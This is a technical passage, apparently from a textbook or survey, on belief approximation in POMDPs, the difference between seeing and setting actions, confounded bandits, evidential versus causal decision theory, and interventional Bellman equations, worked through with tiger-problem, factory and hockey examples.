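In large problems, even an agent with the correct model may be unable to store its exact belief. A system with 40 yes-or-no variables has about a trillion states. Its variables may start out independent, but they tend to become correlated as they influence one another. One remedy is to divide the variables into small groups and ignore the correlations between groups. The designer then has to decide which correlations to keep.

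Poupart and Boutilier (2013), in *Value-Directed Belief State Approximation for POMDPs*, argue that an approximate belief should minimise the loss of reward rather than stay as close as possible to the exact belief. They show the difference with a small factory, where a machine that may be faulty stamps four parts. Parts 1 and 2 each have an 80% chance of being defective if the machine is faulty and a 10% chance otherwise. For parts 3 and 4, the chances are 10% if it is faulty and 5% otherwise. The factory decides on parts 1 and 2 separately but must process or reject parts 3 and 4 together. Processing parts 3 and 4 yields 16 if both are sound, 8 if only one is, and −2,000 if both are defective. Rejecting them yields 3.3.

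Suppose the machine is equally likely to be faulty or sound, and the belief can store only one correlation between parts. Parts 1 and 2 are strongly correlated, but the factory decides on them separately, so their correlation doesn't matter. Parts 3 and 4 are weakly correlated, but ignoring their correlation lowers the estimated chance that both are defective from 0.625% to 0.5625%, which raises the apparent value of processing them from 2.3 to 3.55. The factory then processes them when it should reject them, and loses 1.0 on average.

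Three standard measures of the distance between probability distributions all lead to keeping the correlation between parts 1 and 2, which is the wrong choice. Poupart and Boutilier repeated the test with 1,000 random values for the probability that the machine is faulty. Keeping only the correlation between parts 1 and 2 led to a suboptimal action in 520 cases, with an average loss of 0.69.

Their method starts from a solved POMDP, in which each region of the belief space has its own best plan. For each plan, it finds the other plans that the agent might switch to by mistake after approximating its belief. If B is the largest loss from a single mistake of this kind, approximating the belief at every step loses at most B/(1 − γ) in total.

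Bounds based on the distance between beliefs can be much looser. *Approximate Planning for Factored POMDPs using Belief State Simplification* (2013) gives an upper limit on the expected error in value of

2R_max/(1 − γ)² × √(2ε/η)

where R_max is the largest reward, ε measures the error in the belief, and η measures how quickly randomness in the environment washes out the past. With γ = 0.9, ε = 0.01 and η = 0.5, this comes to 40 times R_max. An agent that received the largest reward at every step would collect only 10 times R_max in total, so the bound is useless in this case.

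Solving the POMDP first is often impossible. *Exploiting Causality for Selective Belief Filtering in Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2016) instead uses causal relations in the environment to save effort. It calls a variable *passive* under an action if the variable can change only when certain parents change. In a robot arm with three joints, for example, turning the third joint leaves the absolute angles of the first two unchanged. The tiger's location is passive when the agent listens, so the prediction step returns the old belief.

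Their method divides the belief into groups of variables. It skips the prediction step for a group if all its variables are passive and no causal chain reaches them from a variable that the action may change. If the groups don't overlap and have no arrows between them within a time step, skipping loses no information. Otherwise the result is approximate. The arrows alone don't show which variables are passive, so the method also checks the probability tables.

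Albrecht and Ramamoorthy tested the method on random systems with 10 to 40 yes-or-no variables. In the largest systems, it was up to 64% faster than the Boyen–Koller method, an established technique that also splits the belief into groups. The advantage shrank when few variables were passive. They could measure accuracy only in the smallest systems, where their method was about as accurate as Boyen–Koller or more accurate. Both methods' errors grew as more variables became passive, because old errors fade more slowly in a more predictable environment.

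They also simulated a warehouse with four robots, 16 movable shelves and more than 10⁴⁵ states. With a central controller, the method was 49% faster than Boyen–Koller and 36% faster than a particle filter, which represents the belief by a large set of sample states. When each robot kept its own belief, the method was 17% and 32% faster, respectively. The robots completed about the same number of tasks with each method, which suggests that the faster updates did not noticeably harm their decisions.

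All these methods assume that the environment's probabilities are known. More recent work learns some or all of the calculation from data:

- Arcieri, Papakonstantinou and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Belief Markov Models for POMDP Inference*, train one neural network to predict the next belief from the current belief and action, and another to correct the prediction using the new observation. Training requires a record of actions and observations but not the hidden states.
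- *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) learns the transition, observation and reward models, then updates the belief by Bayes' rule. The belief is only as good as the learned models.
- *Belief Embedding Tree Search* (2026) uses the true hidden state as the training target, which is possible when a simulator reveals it. The planner still uses the known dynamics to update the belief.
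- *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) compresses the samples in a particle filter into a fixed-length list of numbers for the policy to use.

Training on the true hidden state rewards calibration but doesn't by itself ensure sufficiency, since a network that receives only the last growl would learn the forgetful agent's beliefs. In all these designs, if the policy's only input is the learned belief, the action is independent of the hidden state given that belief. This independence doesn't show that the belief retains everything relevant in the history. To check that, a designer has to test whether adding the history to the belief improves predictions.

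### Inferring another agent's belief

Cognitive scientists use the same kind of network in reverse, to infer people's beliefs from their actions. A belief may be false, so the model needs separate nodes for the belief and the state of the world. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) showed people animations of a student looking for lunch. In one, the student can see a Korean food truck but not the parking space behind a building. The student walks past the Korean truck to look at the other space, finds a Lebanese truck there, and turns back. Observers tend to conclude that the student wanted Mexican food and thought the Mexican truck might be there. The model treats the student as a POMDP agent and uses Bayes' rule to find the combinations of beliefs and desires that best explain the route.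 It matched people's judgements better than a version in which the student knew where every truck was.

Beliefs and desires have to be inferred together because different combinations can lead to the same action. Suppose an agent opens the right-hand door after one growl on the left. It may be overconfident about its hearing, or it may accurately believe there is a 0.85 chance that the tiger is on the left and not mind the tiger much. If it has the accurate belief and opens a door whenever the expected reward exceeds the −1 for listening, any penalty for meeting the tiger below about 63 would explain its choice. Watching the same agent in a round with different rewards could help distinguish the two explanations.

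Researchers originally built such models by hand for each situation. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to propose the relevant variables and estimate their probabilities from a description. If the inference is too uncertain, the system adds mental variables or includes earlier time steps.

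## The effect of an action and the evidence it gives

Anyone who watches an agent act can learn something about its belief, and through the belief something about the world. For example, the agent with the 0.95 threshold opens the right-hand door only after hearing two more growls on the left than on the right. An onlooker who has heard nothing can therefore infer from the agent's choice that the tiger is on the left with probability 0.97. But the choice did not put the tiger there. If somebody makes the agent open the right-hand door at the start of a round, the tiger is on the left only half the time:

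P(tiger left | open right) = 0.97

P(tiger left | do(open right)) = 0.5

The agent itself learns nothing about the tiger from its own choice, because it already knows the belief that led to that choice. The two kinds of probability are therefore equal for the agent. Schulte and Poupart prove a general version of this result, which shows when a learner can treat recorded actions as experiments.

### When seeing an action is as good as setting it

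Let X be a set of observed variables that includes all the parents of the action A and none of its effects. Let Y be any other variables we want to predict, such as the reward or the next state. Then

P(Y | X = x, do(A = a)) = P(Y | X = x, A = a)

provided that a has a positive probability when X = x. In a talk on the paper, Schulte and Poupart explain the idea simply: if we observe both the parents and the child, it doesn't matter whether arrows still connect them. The proof takes four steps, in which u stands for the values of all variables outside X, Y and A:

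1. Setting A removes one factor from the product formula, the action's own table. So P(u, y, x, a) = P(u, y, x | do(a)) × P(a | pa), where pa stands for the values of A's parents.
2. X contains every parent of A, so x determines pa. The extra factor is therefore the same number k for every u and y.
3. Summing over u, and dividing by the sum over both u and y, gives P(y | x, a) = k Σ_u P(u, y, x | do(a)) / k Σ_u,y P(u, y, x | do(a)).
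4. The k cancels, which leaves P(y | x, do(a)).

If X leaves out a parent of A, the factor can vary with u, and we can no longer take it outside the sum.

In the tiger problem, the belief is the action's only parent, so X can be the belief alone. This works even if the belief is inexact. The forgetful agent, which remembers only the last growl, also acts on its belief alone. Suppose it sometimes opens the right-hand door when its belief is 0.85. Its average reward from doing so is the same as it would be if a coin toss decided whether to open that door each time its belief was 0.85. The agent can therefore measure the effects of its choices correctly, although a better memory would help it choose.

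The proof doesn't use the condition that X contains no effects of A. Schulte and Poupart's basic version of the lemma omits this condition, and they add it when they turn to counterfactual questions. Even without such questions, the condition determines whether the result is useful for making a decision. If X includes the dashboard light that comes on when a driver brakes, the equation still holds, but the driver can't consult the light before deciding whether to brake. If X contains no effects of A, setting the action doesn't change the probability of x, so x describes a situation the agent can be in when it chooses.

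The condition that a has positive probability does not always hold. For example, an agent that opens a door only when its belief in one side reaches 0.95 never opens one at 0.85. P(R | B = 0.85, open right) is then undefined, because it is zero divided by zero, but P(R | B = 0.85, do(open right)) is well defined and gives an expected reward of −6.5. We can calculate this figure from the environment's tables, but not from a record of the agent's behaviour alone.

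Exploration provides data about actions that the agent's current policy would not choose. A common method, ε-greedy, chooses an action at random with probability ε and otherwise follows the policy. With three actions and ε = 0.1, the agent takes each action at least 3.3% of the time at every belief it reaches. It will occasionally open the right-hand door at a belief of 0.85, and its average reward on those occasions will approach −6.5. Gathering this information lowers the agent's immediate reward, since listening would have given −1.

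### A shot at goal

Schulte and Poupart illustrate the lemma with their hockey or soccer player. The player has probability 1/2 each of being close to the goal, being healthy, and facing a healthy goalkeeper, and the three are independent. The player shoots only if healthy and close to the goal. A shot scores only if the player is healthy and close to the goal and the goalkeeper is not healthy.

Suppose the learner knows the player's health, as the player does. If the learner *sees* a shot by a healthy player close to the goal, the probability of a score is

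P(score | close, healthy, shot) = (1/2 × 1/2 × 1 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 × 1) = (1/8) / (1/4) = 1/2

In the numerator, the factors are the probabilities that the player is close, that the player is healthy, that such a player shoots, and that the goalkeeper is unfit. If somebody instead *makes* the player shoot, the policy's factor drops out and only the goalkeeper's health is uncertain:

P(score | close, healthy, do(shot)) = 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2

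The two agree, as the lemma requires. Now suppose the learner is the coach, who sees only the player's position. To find the probability of a score after seeing a shot, the coach has to add up the cases of a healthy and an injured player:

P(score and close and shot) = 1/2 × (1/2 × 1 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 0 × 0) = 1/8

P(close and shot) = 1/2 × (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0) = 1/4

P(score | close, shot) = (1/8) / (1/4) = 1/2

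If the coach orders a shot, the player may well be injured:

P(score | close, do(shot)) = 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/4

A healthy player close to the goal scores half the time and an injured one never does, whether the shot is voluntary or ordered by the coach. But a voluntary shot proves that the player is healthy, unlike an ordered one, which gives no evidence about the player's health.

In their talk, Schulte and Poupart turn this into a story about Rick Tocchet, the coach of the Vancouver Canucks. He notices that the Edmonton Oilers score on half their shots from close to the goal, so he tells his own players to shoot whenever they get close. They score only a quarter of the time, and he concludes that they are worse players, but the Oilers were shooting only when healthy.

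The size of the error depends on how strongly health influences the decision to shoot. The probability of a score after an ordered shot is 1/4 in every case. If injured players took half of their close-range chances, the probability after a voluntary shot would fall to 1/3, because some of those shots would come from injured players. If they took all of those chances, it would fall to 1/4 and the error would disappear.

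A hidden cause of an action creates no difference between seeing the action and setting it if the cause affects the outcome only through the action. In another version of the example, the player's health influences the decision to shoot but not the chance of scoring. The coach still can't see the player's health, but the probability of a score from close range is 1/2 whether the shot is seen or set.

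The coach could not work out the 1/4 from the Oilers' games, even with a full set of medical reports. Their injured players never shoot, so the games provide no evidence about what would happen if they did. The zero in the calculation comes from the assumed scoring table.

### From shared observations to causal probabilities

Schulte and Poupart call a set of observed variables *action-sufficient* if the set and the belief node together include every direct cause of the action. For the player, position and health form an action-sufficient set. The coach observes only position, which is not action-sufficient by itself.

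They connect this property of the graph to executable policies, which use only information available to the agent running them. If no arrow into the action is redundant, a set of observed variables is action-sufficient exactly when an agent with those observations could execute the network's policy. The argument has two directions:

- Suppose the observations and the belief include every parent of the action. Once they are known, the action is independent of the hidden state, as in the tiger problem, so the policy is executable. This direction assumes that the action affects only the reward within a time step.
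- Suppose the policy is executable. The hidden state then makes no difference to the action once we know the observations and the belief, so an arrow from the hidden state to the action would be redundant. Since there are no redundant arrows, the observations and the belief must include every parent.

An arrow is redundant if the child's probabilities are the same for every value of the parent. For example, someone might draw an arrow from the tiger's location to the action but give the action the same probabilities for both locations. The policy would still be executable, even though the graph shows the hidden location as a parent of the action.

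Applying the lemma to learning requires only the second direction. This direction holds even if an action can affect other parts of the state within the same time step, as braking affects the dashboard light.

The full argument about learning is a chain of implications:

online learning → shared observations → action-sufficiency → equal conditional and causal probabilities

In *online learning*, an agent learns by acting in the environment. The learner runs the behaviour policy, which generates the data, so it also has access to anything that influences that policy. This is true even when the learner is evaluating a different policy. An ε-greedy agent, for instance, makes random moves that depart from its current greedy policy, but both policies use the same observations. The same is true of data the agent collected earlier, under older versions of its policy.

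When observations are shared, the learner sees every cause of the recorded actions except the belief. The lemma then applies with X consisting of the observations and the belief, so the probabilities of rewards and next states in the data equal those that would result from setting the action. The learner doesn't need to know the causal graph, because this equality holds for any graph in which X includes the causes of the actions. It does need the belief, or enough history to reconstruct it.

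Exploration adds a hidden cause of the action, the random number that determines when the agent explores. This number affects nothing else, so it is harmless for the same reason as the player's health in the version where health has no effect on scoring. Schulte and Poupart allow for such causes in a later, more general definition of action-sufficiency. The exception would be a faulty simulator that used the same random numbers to determine what happens in the environment.

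The condition can also be satisfied without online learning. In the preprint, the learner and the behaviour policy must have the same observations. The published version by Schulte and Poupart requires only that the learner's observations include all those the behaviour policy uses. A coach who knew everything the player knew, and the goalkeeper's health as well, could therefore learn correctly from the player's shots. The condition fails when a program imitates a demonstrator who can see more than the program can.

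Schulte and Poupart also list complete observability as a sufficient condition. Their example is the first phase of AlphaGo's training, in which the go-playing program learned from records of games between masters. Both players and anyone reading the record can see the whole board, which justifies treating the next position as an effect of the move. Predicting who wins is harder, because a strong player chooses different moves and also plays the rest of the game better. Masters may therefore win a larger proportion of games after a certain move than a beginner who copied it would.

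### Can an agent be confounded with itself?

The first step of the chain assumes that an agent knows what causes its own actions. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, studied repeated choices in which unmeasured variables affect both the action and the outcome. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* gives an example of a gambler choosing between two slot machines. Two conditions, one of which is whether the gambler is drunk, each hold half the time. The gambler is drawn to machine 1 if exactly one of the conditions holds and to machine 0 otherwise, without knowing why. The same conditions affect the chance of winning:

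| | Gambler drawn to machine 0 | Gambler drawn to machine 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plays machine 0 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Plays machine 1 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

Gamblers who follow their inclination win 15% of the time, while those who notice which machine they are about to play and then play the other one win 45% of the time. An experimenter who assigned machines by tossing a coin would find that each one pays out 30% of the time, the average of the two rates, and might wrongly conclude that the choice doesn't matter.

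Bareinboim and his co-authors therefore recommend treating the intended action as evidence. If the gambler intends to play x′, the best choice is the machine x with the highest value of

E[Y_x | X = x′]

where Y_x is the payout the gambler would receive from playing x. They prove that the best policy of this kind never does worse than the best policy that ignores the intention. The two do equally well if no hidden variable affects both the intention and the payout. According to Forney, Pearl and Bareinboim, in *Counterfactual Data-Fusion for Online Reinforcement Learners*, standard algorithms that average over such variables can fall further and further behind the best achievable total, without limit.

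Schulte and Poupart accept that people can be unaware of what causes their intentions, and note that this raises deep questions about free will. But they argue that a computer program is different, because its interface defines its possible inputs and hence the causes of its outputs. An online learner has access to the program that chooses its actions, so those causes are unlikely to be hidden from it.

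The disagreement becomes narrower if we give the intention its own node. The two hidden conditions cause the intention, and the intention causes the action. If the gambler records each intention, the action no longer has an unobserved parent, and the lemma applies:

P(payout | intention, do(action)) = P(payout | intention, action)

The gambler can then learn the table above by ordinary trial and error, but must sometimes go against the inclination. A gambler who always follows it never observes either of the 0.45 entries.

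The tiger problem can be changed in the same way. Suppose a faint smell, which the agent doesn't notice, draws it towards one of the doors. Whatever the agent has heard, this is the safe door 70% of the time. After one growl on the left, the agent opens the right-hand door if it feels drawn to it, and otherwise listens again. On the occasions when it opens the door, the probability that the tiger is on the left is

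0.85 × 0.7 / (0.85 × 0.7 + 0.15 × 0.3) ≈ 0.93

so the average reward is about +2.3. A learner that recorded the belief but not the inclination would conclude that opening the right-hand door at a belief of 0.85 is a good idea. Following this advice every time would lose 6.5 on average. But if the agent treats its inclination as another observation, its belief rises to 0.93 when it feels drawn to the right-hand door. Opening that door is then worth +2.3 whether the action is seen or set.

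Schulte and Poupart's premise therefore holds for a program that acts only on inputs the learner also records. It can fail if other causes influence the recorded actions. For example, a safety driver who takes over from a self-driving program may be reacting to something the program's sensors missed. If the log doesn't show who was steering, the program's driving record contains actions whose causes are missing from it. The gambler's problem is more typical of human decision-makers, such as a doctor who chooses a treatment on a hunch, and a program that learns from their records has the same problem.

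### When the environment contains information about the agent

Even a program that records all its inputs may face an environment that can predict what it will do. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, consider agents that are part of their environment. A hidden state s can influence both the agent's action a and what it perceives next, e. There are then two ways to predict the consequences of an action:

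P(e | a) = Σ_s P(s | a) P(e | s, a)

P(e | do(a)) = Σ_s P(s) P(e | s, a)

*Evidential decision theory* uses the first formula, in which the action counts as evidence about the hidden state, while *causal decision theory* uses the second, in which it does not. When s is the player's health, the two formulas are the coach's two calculations, which gave 1/2 and 1/4.

In one example, a parasite makes people attracted to cats and also causes unpleasant symptoms. An agent has to decide whether to pet a kitten, which it would enjoy. Infected people are more likely to pet kittens, so petting the kitten would be a sign of infection, and an evidential agent refrains. A causal agent pets the kitten because doing so can't cause an infection.

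The other main example is Newcomb's problem, in which the agent can take either a closed box or both the closed box and a clear one containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and the two predictions are equally likely beforehand. The expected payoffs are:

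| | Take only the closed box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Causal | $500,000 | $501,000 |

The evidential agent takes one box and the causal agent takes both. With these payoffs, they disagree as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, which is barely better than chance. Everitt and colleagues point out that people often predict one another better than chance, and that a predictor might do much better with an AI system whose source code it can read.

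Evidential and causal decision theory have both been extended to sequences of actions. For an agent with history h, their predictions differ only in the probability they assign to the hidden state, which is P(s | h, a) for an evidential agent and P(s | h) for a causal one. The last step in deriving the belief update requires these two probabilities to be equal. They are equal for any executable policy, so in an ordinary POMDP an agent that knows its own history gets the same answer from both theories.

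When the two quantities differ, the timing of the evidence matters. A causal agent treats an action as evidence only after taking it, when the action is part of its history. An evidential agent can also treat its future plans as evidence. Suppose the agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it before the agent could meet a kitten. An evidential agent that considers its whole plan takes its intention not to pet the kitten as a sign that it is healthy, and skips the doctor. An evidential agent that considers only its next action sees the doctor, and later doesn't pet the kitten. A causal agent sees the doctor and pets the kitten.

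The causal answer depends on how the modeller draws the graph. Everitt and colleagues show that one can merge all the hidden states into a single state without changing the probabilities of actions or perceptions. Evidential agents behave as before, but the causal agent now behaves like the evidential agent that considers only its next action. The same thing happens if the coach draws a graph containing only position, shots and scores. With no node for health, P(score | close, do(shot)) is 1/2, and the coach makes the original mistake despite using the correct formula for an intervention.

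Everitt and colleagues judge the theories by the agent's payoff. By this standard, evidential agents do better in Newcomb's problem and causal agents do better in the kitten problem, so neither theory is right in every case.

Newcomb's problem also shows the limits of Schulte and Poupart's reply. The agent's program may record every input, but its code influences both its choice and the predictor's forecast. A standard POMDP rules this out, because the environment's tables stay the same when the policy changes. To represent such a predictor, the network would need another node for the agent's program, with arrows to both the action and the contents of the box.

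Adding the program to what the agent knows doesn't determine which action it should take. If the code were deterministic and the agent knew both the code and all its inputs, it could work out its action in advance. Every other action a would then have probability zero, so P(e | a) would be undefined. Everitt and colleagues avoid this by requiring the agent's model to give every action a positive probability, even though the policy is deterministic.

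## How the network's values match the standard POMDP value functions

Listening for the tiger gives an immediate reward of −1, so it can only be worthwhile through its effect on later rewards. A *value function* includes these by giving the expected total reward from a given situation onwards, under a particular policy or the best one. POMDP theory has standard value functions for histories and for beliefs. The causal network offers another way to calculate these values, which is to set the action with do() and add up the expected rewards that follow. The results match the standard values if the belief node is exact. If two further conditions hold, they also match when the action is treated as observed rather than set.

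### Values of histories and beliefs

He, Suau and Oliehoek (2020), in *Influence-Augmented Online Planning for Complex Environments*, define the value of a history h under a policy π as the expected discounted reward from following π after h:

V_π(h) = E_π[rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … | h]

If the policy depends only on the exact belief, histories that lead to the same belief have the same value, and we can write that value as V_π(b). If the policy uses other details of the history, two histories with the same belief can have different values. Suppose an agent with one decision left listens if it has heard a growl on the left and then one on the right, but opens a door if it heard them in the opposite order. Its belief is 0.5 in both cases, but the first history has a value of −1 and the second a value of −45.

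The *Q-value* Q_π(b, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a now and follows π afterwards. The two functions determine each other through the *Bellman equation*:

V_π(b) = Σ_a π(a | b) Q_π(b, a)

Q_π(b, a) = Σ_z b(z) R(z, a) + γ Σ_o′ P(o′ | b, a) V_π(b′)

Here b′ is the updated belief after action a and observation o′. The first term of the Q-value is the immediate reward, averaged over the hidden state. The second is the value of the next belief, averaged over what the agent might observe. If part of the state is visible, as in the hockey example, the epistemic state ⟨o, b⟩ replaces b.

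For the best possible policy, a maximum replaces the average over actions:

V*(b) = max_a [Σ_z b(z) R(z, a) + γ Σ_o′ P(o′ | b, a) V*(b′)]

This equation has exactly one solution when there are finitely many states and actions and γ is below 1, according to a standard theorem restated in *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (Anjarlekar, Etesami and Srikant, 2025). A fixed, deterministic rule that maps beliefs to actions achieves this solution.

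Consider the tiger problem with three decisions and no discounting. We work backwards from the last decision, writing b for the probability that the tiger is on the left and Vₙ for the best value with n decisions left. With one decision left,

V₁(b) = max(−1, 110b − 100, 10 − 110b)

where the three terms are the rewards for listening, opening the right-hand door and opening the left-hand door. Opening the right-hand door is better than listening only if b is above 0.9.

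| Decisions left | Belief in "left" | Best action | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | open right | 6.68 |
| 1 | 0.85 | listen | −1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | listen | −1 |
| 2 | 0.85 | listen | 3.72 |
| 2 | 0.5 | listen | −2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | listen | 2.72 |

For example, suppose an agent has two decisions left and a belief of 0.85 that the tiger is on the left. It listens, for a reward of −1. With probability 0.745 it hears another growl on the left and its belief rises to 0.97, which has a value of 6.68 with one decision left. Otherwise its belief falls to 0.5, which has a value of −1. The value of listening is therefore −1 + 0.745 × 6.68 − 0.255 × 1, or about 3.72. An agent with three decisions left and a belief of 0.5 also listens for a reward of −1, and reaches a belief of 0.85 in one side or the other, so its value is −1 + 3.72 = 2.72.

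### The optimal value as a maximum of linear functions

A plan for the remaining decisions specifies a first action and a response to each possible observation. Its expected return depends on where the tiger is. If the plan earns α(left) when the tiger is on the left and α(right) when it is on the right, its value at belief b is

α(left) × b + α(right) × (1 − b)

which is a straight line in b. The pair of numbers is an *alpha-vector*, and in general it has one entry per hidden state. The best achievable value is the maximum over all such plans:

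V*(b) = max_α Σ_z α(z) b(z)

This is why the optimal value is piecewise linear and convex when a finite number of decisions remain, as Smallwood and Sondik found. The best action at b is the first action of the plan whose line is highest there, as Ghavamzadeh and colleagues explain.

With two decisions left, the tiger problem has 27 plans, because the agent chooses one of three actions now and one of three after each of two sounds. Only five distinct lines are ever the highest:

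| Plan | Return if the tiger is on the left | Return if it is on the right | Best when b is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open left, then listen | −101 | +9 | below 0.02 |
| Listen, then open left after a growl on the right, otherwise listen | −16.85 | +7.35 | 0.02 to 0.39 |
| Listen twice | −2 | −2 | 0.39 to 0.61 |
| Listen, then open right after a growl on the left, otherwise listen | +7.35 | −16.85 | 0.61 to 0.98 |
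| Open right, then listen | +9 | −101 | above 0.98 |

At a belief of 0.85, the fourth plan is worth 0.85 × 7.35 − 0.15 × 16.85 = 3.72, as before.

With three decisions left there are 3 × 27² = 2,187 plans. A solver can discard any plan whose line is never the highest, but the number of remaining plans can still grow very quickly. Finding the best policy for a POMDP is PSPACE-complete, so an efficient method for all cases is very unlikely to exist.

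Anjarlekar and colleagues approximate the problem by treating the last l actions and observations as the state. They prove that the error in the optimal value shrinks exponentially as l grows, provided that every Bayesian update reduces the distance between any two beliefs by at least a fixed proportion. Listening for the tiger doesn't meet this condition, because if one agent is certain that the tiger is on the left and another is certain that it is on the right, their beliefs will get no closer however many growls they hear.

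### The interventional Bellman equation

In the network, conditioning on an action can reveal something about its causes, while setting it cannot. Schulte and Poupart obtain an interventional Bellman equation by replacing a with do(a):

Q_π(⟨o, b⟩, do(a)) = E[R | o, b, do(a)] + γ Σ_o′ P(o′ | o, b, do(a)) V_π(⟨o′, b′⟩)

V_π(⟨o, b⟩) = Σ_a π(a | ⟨o, b⟩) Q_π(⟨o, b⟩, do(a))

The *interventional Q-value* on the left of the first line is the expected return after setting the current action from outside and leaving later ones to π. The same equations with a in place of do(a) define the network's *conditional* Q-value. Schulte and Poupart prove that the two are equal if the observations are action-sufficient. To show that both also equal the standard POMDP value, we need three assumptions:

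- the observation and the belief together include every cause of the action;
- the belief node is exact;
- the network's policy gives positive probability to every action we want to evaluate, in every epistemic state where we evaluate it.

The proof compares the equations term by term:

1. Setting an action does not change the hidden state in which the agent chooses it, so P(z | o, b, do(a)) = P(z | o, b).
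2. Because the belief is exact, P(z | o, b) = b(z). The expected reward after do(a) is therefore Σ_z b(z) R(z, o, a), and the probability of the next observation is Σ_z′ P(o′ | z′, o, a) Σ_z P(z′ | z, o, a) b(z). These are the terms of the standard Bellman equation.
3. Since o and b include every cause of the action and the action has positive probability, the lemma on seeing and setting actions lets us replace do(a) with a in both terms.
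4. The next belief b′ is the same function of b, o, a and o′ in all three equations. With no decisions left, every value is zero. If the values agree with n decisions left, they agree with n + 1, because the equations combine the same numbers in the same way.

If the process never ends, γ is below 1, and rewards are bounded, the Bellman equation for a given policy has only one solution, so three identical equations must have the same solution.

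Only the third step uses the assumptions about the action's causes and probability. An exact belief is enough to make the interventional values match the standard ones.

Textbook POMDPs treat actions as interventions. The transition function T(s, a, s′) takes the action as an input, and the action has no distribution until someone adds a policy, even in textbooks that write the function like a conditional probability, P(s′ | s, a). The standard reward term also treats the action as an intervention, because it averages over b(z), the belief before the action. Averaging over P(z | o, b, a) would treat the action as evidence about the hidden state.

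Simulators work in the same way. The planner POMCP draws hidden states from the agent's current belief, tries possible actions in a simulator and averages the returns. He et al. made this faster in a game where agents in a ring compete for the chairs between them. The planning agent's success depends directly only on its two neighbours, so they simulated just those interactions and trained a neural network to predict what the neighbours would do. In games with up to 129 agents, the planner got about the same return as with a full simulator, and its simulations were much faster when there were many agents. They collected the training data while the planning agent acted at random. Random actions have no hidden causes, so what the network learned about their consequences also holds for actions that the planner sets.

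### When an action never occurs or the belief is inexact

An agent that follows the best three-step policy never opens a door at the start, so the conditional Q-value of that action is undefined. The interventional Q-value is −47, the sum of the average reward for opening a door (−45) and the best value of the two remaining decisions (−2).

An inexact belief causes a different problem. Recall the forgetful agent, which assigns 0.85 to the side of the last growl and ignores everything earlier. Suppose it listens twice, then opens the right-hand door if its belief in "left" is 0.85, and otherwise listens a third time. It has just heard its first growl, on the left. Its true expected return from here is

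−1 + 0.745 × 6.68 − 0.255 × 1 ≈ 3.72

because a second growl on the left would make it 97% likely that the tiger is there. But consider a Bellman equation that uses only the agent's belief. At the third decision, a belief of 0.85 covers agents that have heard two growls on the left and agents that have heard one on the right and then one on the left. On average the tiger is on the left 85% of the time, so opening the right-hand door has a value of −6.5. The equation then gives

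−1 + 0.745 × (−6.5) − 0.255 × 1 ≈ −6.10

If the first growl came from the right, the error goes the other way. The equation gives −3.40, while the true value is −13.22.

*A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) describes the general problem. A Bellman equation over an agent's internal state has a unique solution, but that solution may differ from the true expected return if the internal state leaves out relevant history. Causal inference doesn't solve this, because the forgetful agent's belief is the only cause of its action. The conditional and interventional probabilities therefore agree at each step, and the equation gives −6.10 with either.

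### The sports example over several steps

If a cause of the action is hidden, the conditional and interventional values can differ. Schulte and Poupart show this by extending their sports example over time. The player and the goalkeeper are each either healthy or injured throughout. If the player is close to the goal and doesn't shoot, the team stays close with probability 1/2. After a shot, or once the team has moved away, it gets no further chances. A goal is worth 1, and there is no discounting.

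As before, the recorded players shoot only when healthy and close to the goal, and the coach cannot see their health. Half of those who are close shoot, so the coach considers a policy where any player who is close shoots with probability 1/2.

Let V be the value of this policy for a player who is close to the goal. A shot that the coach orders scores with probability 1/4, so the interventional equation is

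V = 1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2 × V

and V = 1/6. A direct calculation confirms this. A healthy player who follows the policy scores with probability 1/3 in the end, an injured player never scores, and half of the players are healthy.

A shot that the coach merely observes scores with probability 1/2. In their 2024 preprint, Schulte and Poupart put this figure into the same equation:

V = 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 × V

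This gives V = 1/3, twice the true value. But the calculation counts shooting as evidence of health without counting a failure to shoot near the goal as evidence of injury. In the recorded games, a healthy player close to the goal always shoots. One who doesn't must be injured and will never score, so the second term should be zero. The conditional value is then 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The recorded players achieve exactly this value, since half of them are healthy, and the healthy ones shoot immediately and score half the time.

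| Calculation | Chance that a shot scores | Belief in health after a missed chance | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional, as in the preprint | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Conditional, with the belief updated | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Interventional | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/6 |

The belief stays at 1/2 in the preprint's calculation because the standard update formula assumes that the agent holding the belief could execute the policy. The coach can't execute the recorded players' policy, because it depends on their health. The formula therefore leaves out the information in their choices, as it did with the zookeeper who knew where the tiger was. The coach's own policy is a coin toss, which contains no information about anybody's health, so leaving the belief at 1/2 is correct for that policy.

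Correcting the 1/3 does not affect Schulte and Poupart's main conclusion. The conditional value still exceeds what the coach's policy would earn. The recorded policy's value is 1/4, and choosing shots at random with the same overall frequency does not reproduce it.

The coach could do better by ordering every player close to the goal to shoot. This earns 1/4, as much as the recorded players earn, because an injured player loses nothing by shooting in this model. A coach who relied on the conditional values would choose the same policy but expect it to earn 1/2. This mistake would change the decision if another action were worth between 1/4 and 1/2. If passing were worth 0.3, for instance, the coach would wrongly order a shot, even though passing would have the higher interventional value.

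### Setting actions and setting a policy

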